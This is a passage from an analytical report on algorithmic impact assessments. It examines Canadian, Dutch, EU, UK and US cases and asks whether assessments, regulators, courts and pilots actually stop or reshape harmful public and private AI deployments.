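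The only measurement in the form is a 90 per cent rate at which the model "accurately identifies" claims whose benefit would stay the same. This could mean that nine in ten of the claims the model marks as unchanged really need no change. If the department closed 100,000 claims on that basis, it would close 10,000 wrongly. It could also mean that the model correctly marks nine in ten of the claims that need no change, in which case the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people would also have their claims closed. The analyst does name the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person is owed a higher benefit.

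The department has two main safeguards against that. Staff check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and an officer will do the full recalculation if the claimant inquires. But the department does not have to notify anyone about a system at this level, and a claimant who has never heard of the model has little reason to inquire.

The department consulted its own specialists in data, policy, law, communications and privacy, and nobody outside the federal government. It rated the effect on equality as "little to no impact" without carrying out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for checking how a policy affects different groups.

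The raw score was 30, which put the model in Level I, the lowest of the four. Adding up the points for each answer shows where the 30 came from:

| Answers about | Points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, data sources and links to other systems | 18 |
| Effects on rights, equality, health, income and the environment | 5 |
| The type of decision and degree of automation | 3 |
| How long effects last and whether they are reversible | 2 |
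| What happens if the department does not use the system | 2 |

The five points for effects came from five answers of "little to no impact", worth one point each, so the answers with the weakest reasons added almost nothing to the score. Most of the points came from facts that are easy to check, such as whether the system uses personal information.

The model may still be a good idea, because a 10 per cent error rate on dormant claims could be better than a backlog that officers would never clear. To judge that, a reader would need to know how many claims now go unexamined, for how long, and how many underpaid people the model would miss.

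### Sorting visa applications

Since January 2022, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software to sort all visitor visa applications from abroad. *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022), the notice that announced this, lists the aims as efficiency and better service as applications increase. A briefing that May, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), adds shorter processing times and less clerical work for officers. The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find some applicants eligible, such as some people Canada has approved in the past ten years, but only an officer can refuse an applicant.

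*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the system's assessment with what applicants write online. The department had consulted more widely than the employment insurance team, and its outside contacts included academics, the Privacy Commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. The National Research Council, a federal research body, also carried out a technical review, and its reviewers praised the method as "excellent, simple and clear". But they mainly examined how the department built the model, and they did so in 2018, before the rules on assessments existed. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that their report does not cover everything those rules now require. A technical review also cannot show that applicants wait less.

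The department rated the system as Level II, moderate impact, but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Its reasons were that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable decisions and follows the law. These reasons address refusals but not waiting times. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers can process 100 applications a day and have 10,000 to get through, so the last applicant waits 100 days. The system marks 4,000 as simple, and each of these now takes a tenth of the time. If the department keeps all its officers, they finish in 64 days and everyone gains. If it moves half of them to other work, the simple applications take 8 days, but the last of the other applicants waits 128 days, four weeks longer than before, even though the system has refused nobody. Whether these other applicants benefit depends on staffing, which an assessor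 could discuss but the department's three reasons don't cover.

To see how applicants experience the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, dating from June 2021 to September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic and read the three groups specific to visitor visas, about 5 per cent of the total. One poster said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour stopover for having too little money, although the friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. A pregnant poster who wanted her parents with her for the birth had already received one refusal and feared that a second would count against them. Others compared waiting times to guess when they would hear back.

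These Reddit posts are weak evidence about the software, because Reddit users are not typical applicants, deleted posts are missing, and posters cannot see how the system sorted their application or whether it made any difference. The posts are more useful for identifying harms to look for. An assessor who considers only legal rights will not list a grandparent's absence from a birth, although the family may care about that more than anything else on the form.

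### Effects that somebody can reverse

Two older Canadian assessments also relied on a person to correct mistakes. During the pandemic, travellers to Canada used an app called ArriveCAN to submit proof of vaccination. Its 2021 assessment gave it a low score because border officers made the decisions and could check documents by hand, so any errors would be brief. In the summer of 2022, a faulty update caused the app to send quarantine instructions to about 10,000 vaccinated travellers. Canada's Privacy Commissioner later investigated the error. The assessors could not have foreseen that particular fault, but an officer can withdraw a quarantine order only for the days that remain, so the error was less reversible than the score implied.

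The other system reads the comments that employers add when they report that someone has stopped working. It predicts a simple action, such as ignoring the comment or recording a different reason for leaving. The department limited it at first to simple comments and judged the effects small and reversible. But people who leave a job without good cause generally cannot claim regular employment insurance, so a wrongly recorded reason could leave someone without income until an officer corrects it. The harm would depend on the person's savings, which the question about reversibility does not take into account.

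### Dutch volunteers, a streaming company and the courts

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) comes closer to a real weighing of interests. A team with different specialisms discusses an algorithm's expected benefits and its effects on rights, then decides whether to use it, change it or drop it. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots with Dutch organisations, most of them municipalities and other public bodies. A moderator guided each team through the questions. The algorithms ranged from simple rules to machine learning, and some were already in use.

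Straatman and colleagues report that participants who had doubted the tool's usefulness were always pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing why colleagues in other roles had made certain choices. They also found the process slow, had trouble bringing together everyone they needed, and often did not know when an answer was good enough. Some worried that teams would treat the assessment as a box to tick and write whatever answer they wanted.

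These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable setting. The organisations volunteered, and the organisers looked beyond municipalities because too few municipalities applied. Utrecht University designed the tool, ran about half the pilots and helped write the evaluation, and the project aimed partly to promote the tool. Straatman and colleagues collected participants' impressions but did not measure whether the algorithms improved.

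Companies rarely let researchers see their assessments. An exception is a large audio-streaming platform, where Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with the teams that build its recommendation and subscription systems and interviewed eight people about the process (*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, 2024). One of the template's more than two dozen questions was whether a system produced unequal results for listeners or for the people who make the music and podcasts. Teams that had no test for this had to describe the one they needed and say when they planned to run it.

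The teams struggled with technical problems such as how to measure fairness, with ageing software and unclear responsibilities, and with competition for staff and time. Ashar and colleagues note that the assessments did not directly involve people who might have been harmed. The company also used the assessments to inform product strategy and to manage risks for its "highest-priority surfaces and users", so its interests shaped which harms took priority. One streaming service cannot represent all companies, and a poor playlist matters less than being wrongly refused a flat.

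Because European firms need not publish their data protection impact assessments, outsiders mostly see the ones that end in a dispute. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police had not properly assessed the risks of live facial recognition, because the force had wrongly assumed that its use respected the right to private life. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had not adequately assessed the risks of its AI chatbot, particularly to children. The regulator accepted a revised assessment the following year. Such cases overrepresent bad assessments, but they show that an assessment can look complete and still fail because of one mistaken assumption near the start.

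### Why the answers are thin

People who sponsor a project often assess it too. The employment insurance analyst worked for the branch with the backlog and had presumably thought far more about the backlog than about dignity. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) drew on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. It found that their employers' business aims put customers ahead of marginalised groups, and that the teams had little contact with the people their systems affected. One developer told the EU agency that too few customers asked about fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines on them. Even an honest assessor who believes in a project will find it easier to describe its benefits than to imagine its harms.

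Other critics blame the template. By Das and colleagues' count, only nine of the 65 risk questions in the Canadian form call for a long answer. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the completed form for a tool that reads employee reviews, and found yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate and little about why the tool might do harm. Without those reasons, outsiders cannot hold the designers responsible or suggest improvements. But the employment insurance analyst had boxes for explanations and filled six of them with the same paragraph, so adding boxes would help only if someone could send back bad answers.

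Lack of skill is a third explanation, and the EU interviews support it. In some cases two people discussing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk under the AI Act, and several organisations wanted templates or training. Canadian officials told Kaye that IT departments had often run the early assessments without people who understood law or social effects, and that mixed teams did better, though this was their impression and not a measurement. The Dutch pilots are consistent with it, since the teams that found the discussions useful had a moderator and colleagues from several fields. An expert in the EU study described a simpler method that would at least have brought up the right to education, in which assessors go through about 50 rights and rule out those that do not apply.

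Lack of skill cannot fully explain thin AI impact assessments, so training in AI will not be enough to fix them. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review that covers assessments of new regulations and environmental plans, found that officials often do the minimum, begin late and have little room to consider alternatives, even though these are established fields with decades of guidance.

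Secrecy keeps weak answers from being challenged. The employment insurance team had documented how it tests data for bias, resolves data quality problems and deals with outdated data, but it published none of these documents. The visa assessment also refers to many documents that the public cannot see. California no longer requires businesses to include benefits and harms in the report that regulators can demand. By contrast, when the immigration department released its full gender-based analysis of a system for youth work permits, lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system sorted people. Kaye reports that the release surprised the immigration lawyer William Tao.

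People may also write less in a published assessment because they expect critics to read it. The EU agency had to promise anonymity to get its interviews. A private assessment might therefore be franker than a public one, but outsiders could not check whether it was.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having two equally trained teams, one from the sponsoring department and one from outside, assess the same system. If the department's team found no trade-offs and the outside team found several, the sponsor's interest would be the likelier cause. If both found few, the likelier cause would be the template or a lack of information. Officials have so far worked more on the form and its timing than on who fills it in. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covered departments' reasons for automating, the peer reviews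 and when departments should release their assessments.

### Changes made before anyone publishes

Defenders of impact assessment can reply to critics that a published assessment reporting no harms could be a sign of success. A team that notices a harm while filling in the form may fix it, and the final version will then describe a harmless system.

In the EU interviews, a school deployer realised that reading software might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they may not know certain words or references. It asked the developer to adjust the texts and add a way to register second-language learners. The streaming company's template includes a question about changes the team has already made to reduce harm. Participants in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), who were AI practitioners and compliance experts, expected to use such a template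 while designing a system as well as for compliance before launch.

In the visa system, concern about accountability shaped the design. The National Research Council's reviewers suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. The department kept its decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple tests, because staff could explain it. But that exchange came from a technical review, and applicants still cannot see the tests.

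The evidence for this defence is weaker than it sounds. The school noticed the problem with its software, but the agency found no structured assessment of rights at any deployer, so a form probably did not prompt the discovery. The template's participants described what they hoped to do. The Dutch teams reported new insights, but these may not change an algorithm that is already running. Nobody has compared systems whose designers completed an assessment with similar systems whose designers did not.

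Canada could easily test the defence by publishing both the questionnaire that a department completes at the design phase and the one it completes before launch, to show what changed in between. For instance, if the employment insurance team had begun with a model that closed far more underpaid people's claims, the earlier form might have shown this, and the 90 per cent figure would then look like an achievement.

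## Whether assessments stop deployments

Even a thin assessment would protect people if it sometimes kept a harmful system out of use. After assessing a system, an organisation can refuse to deploy it, withdraw it later, redesign it, reclassify it so that the rules no longer apply, or approve it unchanged. In the letting example, the system without safeguards wrongly refuses 50 more applicants a year than the staff did, so these five responses would affect applicants very differently.

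| Outcome | What the letting company does | Extra wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Keeps manual screening | 0 |
| Withdrawn | Runs the system for a year, then returns to manual screening | 50 in the first year, then 0 |
| Redesigned | Adds the safeguards | 25 |
| Reclassified | Has an employee sign off each refusal, so that rules on automated decisions don't apply | 50, or fewer if the employee catches mistakes |
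| Approved unchanged | Goes ahead | 50 |

A company might drop its screening software and return to manual screening because an impact assessment predicted 50 wrongful refusals, or because the supplier doubled its price. A public list of systems would show the software as retired either way, so the list wouldn't show whether the assessment caused the change.

### A deadline for federal agencies

The US government has tried a comply-or-stop rule on a large scale. Vought's memo of April 2025 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply by then. The 2024 memo had already required agencies to stop using non-compliant systems from December 2024, as Just Security recounts.

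Reporters at the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Homeland Security had not yet posted an update to its AI inventory. It posted one in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version.

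| Agency | High-impact uses ended or moved back a stage | Uses moved out of the category | Gaps in the uses that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 4 | None reported | None reported for 90 deployed uses |
| Labor | Any that fell short, number not given | None reported | None reported for its one use |
| NASA | Any that fell short, number not given | None reported | Monitoring rules and independent review unfinished for its one use |
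| State | 1 | None reported | No information on appeals for 2 uses |
| Energy | None reported | 2 | Not reported |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | 1 | 1 use not yet compliant |
| Homeland Security (July) | 4 | At least 2 | No appeal process for 1 new use |

Veterans Affairs has the most useful figures. Of 94 high-impact uses, it kept 90 in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired the other four (about 4 per cent) or moved them back to the stage before deployment. The Labor Department's spokesperson said it had paused or ended any use that fell short, but its previous inventory didn't give risk levels, so outsiders can't tell which uses these were.

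Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, retired two high-impact tools. The "Hurricane Score" had since 2019 rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other tool used a language model to score job applicants' résumés. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE began using the résumé tool in January 2026, before it had finished the testing, the impact assessment or the independent review. ICE had retired the tool by July. This is the closest any of these cases comes to the rule working as written, but ICE gave no reason for the retirement. NBC News had reported that an AI résumé tool, possibly the same one, had led ICE to send untrained recruits to field offices.

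The 365 days allowed ICE to use its face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, before finishing an impact assessment. Agents began using it in May 2025, a month after the memo. In January 2026 ICE was still working on the assessment, had not identified the app's potential impacts and had no appeal process for people the app misidentified. When an assessment comes this late, an agency can no longer refuse to deploy the tool, only withdraw it, which is harder because staff already depend on it.

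Missing the deadline also had no obvious penalty. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on five high-impact uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Four had no documents on how staff had tested the data. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), the IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using, almost six months after the deadline to finish them or stop using the systems.

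Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies published their lists of uses before the compliance deadline, and some may have left a field blank even though the safeguard existed. Still, if agencies had treated every gap as non-compliance, they would have had to fill most of the gaps within weeks or switch off most of their high-impact AI. They have announced much smaller changes than that, and several filled in the missing fields around the deadline.

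### Leaving the category

An agency can also avoid the rule by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as face recognition by police, decisions on benefits and the screening of job applicants. An official may overturn that presumption by telling the agency's chief AI officer in writing that the AI's output isn't a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects.

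Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32, or 15 per cent, were not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and one of the 32 ranks threats for FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 were labelled high-impact in 2025.

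Federal agencies determined that 110 AI uses presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. As of January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security had exempted 46 uses and accepted 51. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services accepted only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. The department exempted 13.

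Some of these decisions are sensible. The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at one laboratory. NASA said it had identified three uses as potentially high-impact, assessed them, and concluded that they did not meet the definition. NASA was right to let the assessment inform the classification.

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, defended a broader exemption in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office advised that AI that evaluates job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. On this argument, the official's own review justifies the decision, so the AI's output isn't a principal basis for it. The office also said that agencies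 had been too cautious and that avoiding AI hinders better hiring.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, replied that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will obviously influence who gets the job. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, because it can be very hard to tell whether it is a principal basis for the decision.

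Both sides' arguments depend on how much officials depart from the AI's suggestions, which has not been measured. An agency could measure this by giving officials altered recommendations for a sample of old files. If reversing the recommendation changed the decision in 40 files out of 100, it would be hard to deny that the AI was a principal basis for many decisions. If it changed the decision in only two, the Office of Personnel Management's argument would look sound. But an agency would normally gather this evidence through the testing and assessment that the exemption lets it skip.

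An agency can also reclassify a tool in a way that looks like a redesign. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services listed a tool that would sort reports about the safety of migrant children released from its care and recommend which ones staff should read first. Its 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under another name, but the description mentions only extracting information from the reports, and the department exempted it. If the department dropped the recommendations, the tool became less risky because it could no longer push an urgent report down the queue. If it changed only the description, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards. The published entries don't show which happened.

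An agency can publish less about a tool after downgrading it. In July 2026, Customs and Border Protection moved a tool for checking travellers' identities out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database, which officers use as a search tool. Some downgrades may not appear in the record at all. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April, and FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses.

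### Waivers and pilots

The memo also explicitly lets a chief AI officer waive a safeguard to protect critical operations or if following it would increase risks overall. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that 17 of the 20 compliance plans agencies had published by autumn 2025 described a process for granting waivers, but none of the agencies said it had approved one. By April 2026 the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

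Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a use is easier for an agency. The chief AI officer must personally decide on each waiver, report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the waiver lifts only the safeguards it names. A decision that a use isn't high-impact lifts all of them, and OMB sees it only on request. Agencies must publish a summary of both kinds of decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks for information on waivers alongside the inventories, so the small number of waivers probably isn't just a gap in reporting.

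Pilots are exempt too, if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo doesn't define "limited". Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of uses with a known status were in a pilot or an earlier stage, so the exemption could cover a large share of federal AI.

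ICE began using a tool that captures and analyses licence plates in September 2025. In July 2026 it moved the tool back to pilot status without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". Drivers can't opt out of having their plates photographed, so the opt-out condition, which would matter most to the people affected, doesn't apply. If ICE actually limited the pilot to a few places, it would still expose fewer drivers than full use.

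In September 2026 Homeland Security went further with a new internal directive. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in it, including prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so on paper the officer can't use it to set aside Vought's memo. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the officer needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices, doesn't have to tell Congress or the public, and can grant a waiver with no expiry date. A single official can therefore approve a deployment that the directive would otherwise stop.

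### A model that failed its pilot

The American exemption for pilots is based on the assumption that a small trial does little harm. Amsterdam's experience suggests that pilots also matter because they can reveal what an assessment missed.

From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and an employee would check the applications it flagged. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted experts, tested for bias, added technical safeguards and asked people the system would affect for their views. The city went ahead despite the objections of the welfare clients' council.

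Early tests showed bias, and the developers adjusted the model. The city then tried it on real applications in 2023. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Staff went back to choosing which applications to investigate. The story became widely known only in June 2025, when MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published their investigation.

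The city stopped the project because of the results of its live pilot, after expert advice and a documented ethical process had let it go ahead. The earlier work still helped, because the city had already decided which groups to compare and had data to compare them with. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city had also committed to deciding after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. An organisation that signs a long contract before its pilot is much less free to act on a bad result.

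Dutch politics probably also helped. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm's leading role in a childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. Amsterdam's officials knew how badly a biased fraud model could damage them politically. A private letting company has no comparable reason to abandon a system because of errors that only its applicants notice.

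A test also ended an English project to predict who would commit serious violence with a knife or gun. West Midlands Police led the work for several forces. In 2020 *Wired* reported that the developers had found a coding error. They had believed up to 75 per cent of the model's predictions were right, but the corrected figure was below 20 per cent. The force's ethics committee then rejected the model in its existing form. An outside body did have a say in this refusal, but if the developers had not found the error and told the committee, it would have been judging a model that appeared to work.

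### What regulators can do

EU data protection law allows a regulator to step in before a system starts. Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to consult the regulator when a high risk remains. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks, and it can use its other powers, including a ban.

But the organisation's own assessment triggers the duty to consult the regulator. If the letting company grades its residual risk as moderate, it doesn't have to consult, so a company that wants to avoid a possible ban has a reason to grade the risk that way. Regulators have published few figures on these consultations, so it isn't possible to say how often they happen or how often a regulator objects. A low number of consultations could mean that firms' safeguards work or that firms underrate the remaining risk.

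Regulators have even less power under Article 27 of the AI Act. A deployer must notify the national authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. Canada requires approval from within government instead, from a department's most senior official for a Level III system and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for a Level IV system.

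In 2019 the French region of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur wanted to test facial recognition at the gates of two secondary schools, in Nice and Marseille. It sent its impact assessment to the national regulator, the CNIL, which concluded that the plan was neither necessary nor proportionate because staff could check badges instead. The CNIL's opinion was only advisory, but in February 2020 an administrative court in Marseille annulled the region's decision in a case brought by civil liberties groups, a union and a parents' federation, and the test never started. The court also doubted that pupils could freely consent to a system run by people with authority over them.

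Sweden's regulator dealt with a similar plan only after a school in Skellefteå had used facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. In August 2019 it fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, partly because the municipality had done an inadequate assessment and hadn't consulted the regulator first. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for pilots, and the small scale of the trial didn't excuse these failures.

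In February 2024 the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ordered Serco Leisure and the trusts it works with to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres, and to delete data they had no legal duty to keep. The company hadn't shown why it couldn't use ID cards or fobs, and it hadn't offered staff a clear alternative. Serco said it would comply.

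In both the French and the British case, the regulator could point to a cheap substitute. Regulators look for one at the necessity step of the proportionality test, and if they find it, they do not have to decide how much an employee's fingerprint is worth compared with accurate timesheets. The necessity step also makes it harder for them to stop a system when the alternative is much slower or more expensive, as the letting company would claim its alternative is.

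A missing assessment can also delay a product. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's regulator said it hadn't received an impact assessment. Google launched Bard a month later, with more information for users and more control over their data. This modest redesign happened because the regulator had asked for the assessment before the launch.

### What the court decided about South Wales Police

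The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020) is often cited as proof that a bad assessment can stop a system. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2019, a lower court found the force's data protection impact assessment adequate, even though the assessment made a mistaken assumption about the right to private life.

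The deficient assessment was one of three successful grounds. The court also held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force's policies would have been unlawful even with a perfect assessment.

Bridges lost on the question closest to cost-benefit analysis. He argued that the force should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, not just the effect on him. The court replied that a negligible effect on each person does not gain weight because many people experience it, and that balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication." An analyst who adds up all gains and losses would disagree, since very small losses to half a million people can add up to a large one. Scanlon's view fits the judgment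 better, at least where nobody suffers a serious loss. But the court's method would allow a force to scan any number of faces for a real benefit, as long as each scan did little harm.

The judgment led to a pause and a redesign. The court declared that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully but didn't ban live facial recognition. The force revised its policies and documents, and the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the software. It found no statistically significant difference by race or sex at the setting the force planned to use. By 2023 the force was using the technology again, including at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff. People in Cardiff gained clearer rules and evidence about bias, but those who object to the scanning itself got only a temporary halt.

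| System | What did the stopping | What the organisation's own assessment did | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam welfare model | A live pilot, then the city's decision | Let the project go ahead, with measures of bias in place | Staff choose cases again |
| Violence prediction in the West Midlands | The discovery of a coding error, then an ethics committee | No reported role | Abandoned in that form |
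| Facial recognition at two French schools | The regulator, then a court | Supported the plan | Never started |
| Attendance checks at a Swedish school | The regulator fined the municipality after the trial | Inadequate | The trial had ended |
| Google's Bard in the EU | The regulator | Missing when the regulator asked | Launched a month later with changes |
| Live facial recognition in South Wales | A court | Deficient | Resumed with new policies |
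| Biometric attendance at Serco Leisure | The regulator | Did not prevent the use | No resumption reported |

No organisation in these cases stopped a deployment on its own because of its assessment. The cases are all public disputes or published failures, so they leave out any organisation that quietly dropped a deployment after reading its assessment. They suggest that outsiders get much of their power from a required document, which the French regulator could dispute and Bridges could use as a ground for appeal.

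### Why governments cancel systems

*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. It records the factors behind each decision, often several for one system. In about half of the cases, officials doubted that the system worked well enough. Campaigners' criticism or protest was a factor in roughly four in ten cases, and so was critical press coverage. Legal action was a factor in nearly a third. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias were a factor in only about a fifth.

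If these proportions are typical, a system is more likely to end because it fails at its purpose than because it harms the people it affects. An assessment that seriously tested the expected benefits might stop more systems than one that listed more harms. Neither the Canadian score nor Article 27 of the AI Act is designed to test benefits, though the 2025 US memo at least covers them.

The Data Justice Lab's cases are not a random sample. Redden and colleagues relied on public sources, and a cancellation reaches the press more easily if campaigners or lawyers were involved. The share of systems that fail without any protest is probably higher than these cases suggest. Their study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether systems with an assessment were more or less likely to end than systems without one.

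Standing ethics committees could fill part of the gap between an organisation's own assessor and a court. West Midlands Police and the local police and crime commissioner set one up in 2019. It advises on data projects before and during development and publishes its minutes. It can recommend approval, changes or rejection, but the chief constable decides. *Ethical Review to Support Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2024), by Marion Oswald and colleagues, found that the committee's questions had influenced projects, but that it depended on the force's cooperation and resources and its members didn't always learn what became of their advice. Oswald chaired the committee, so she knew its work closely but also had an interest in the study's findings.

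This kind of committee sees proposals that never reach the public, so its minutes include refusals and redesigns that a list of deployed systems would miss. The violence prediction model is known partly because of these minutes. Few other police forces have published anything similar.

### Counting systems that never started

An invented example shows how wrong estimates of how often assessments stop deployments could be. Suppose public bodies propose 100 AI systems in a year. They drop 20 before anyone opens the assessment form, five because managers expect the assessment to go badly and 15 for lack of money. They drop another ten because of what they learn while filling it in. They redesign 25 of the remaining 70 and approve 45 unchanged. Later, a newspaper investigation forces them to withdraw one.

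A researcher who follows up all 70 published assessments finds only one stopped system, or 1.4 per cent, and the assessment wasn't what stopped it. A researcher who somehow learns about every dropped project and credits them all to the assessments gets 30 per cent. The correct figure is 15 per cent, but finding it requires knowing which projects were dropped and why. Neither researcher counts the 25 redesigns, which may have helped more people than the refusals did.

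US inventories have most of these gaps. They include retired uses, about 9 per cent of the 2025 total, but the category mixes low-risk tools with high-impact ones, and agencies rarely explain a retirement. According to FedScoop, an official told the GAO, Congress's audit office, that the IRS might shelve a model for choosing tax returns to audit because it no longer had the staff to do the audits. If it did, a future inventory would list the model as retired, just like one that had failed its assessment. The GAO also found that the IRS had left out AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. Homeland Security deleted its entry for a customer service assistant instead of marking it as retired. Some agencies don't give each use a permanent number, which is partly why Brookings could match only about half of the 2024 entries with later ones.

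A better record would start when someone first asks for money or staff. The public body would give each proposal a permanent number and log every change of status, including a move to pilot status or out of a regulated category, with the reason and supporting evidence. It could keep sensitive projects out of the public version and still publish yearly totals. An official other than the project's sponsor should record the reason, because the sponsor may prefer to blame the budget. This would cost little for a government that already keeps an inventory, but it would miss ideas that staff never proposed because they wanted to avoid the assessment form.

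Researchers also need a comparison to find out whether assessments cause projects to end. The AI Act will provide one in December 2027, when Article 27 begins to require rights assessments from private lenders that score creditworthiness, but not from ordinary private employers that use AI to choose staff. Both groups face most of the act's other duties for high-risk systems. If surveys before and after that date showed that lenders had started to drop or redesign more systems than employers had, the rights assessment would be a likely cause. An economic shock to lending could produce the same pattern, though, and researchers would need several years of figures to rule that out.

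A higher rate of stopping wouldn't by itself show that assessments work well. If the letting company refused the version with safeguards because an employee found the form too daunting, 25 people a year would avoid a wrongful refusal, but applicants as a group would lose $100,000 a year and the company $500,000. To learn how many refusals had protected anyone, a government would have to combine the log with later checks on some of the systems that went ahead and on what happened to people where an organisation kept its old process.
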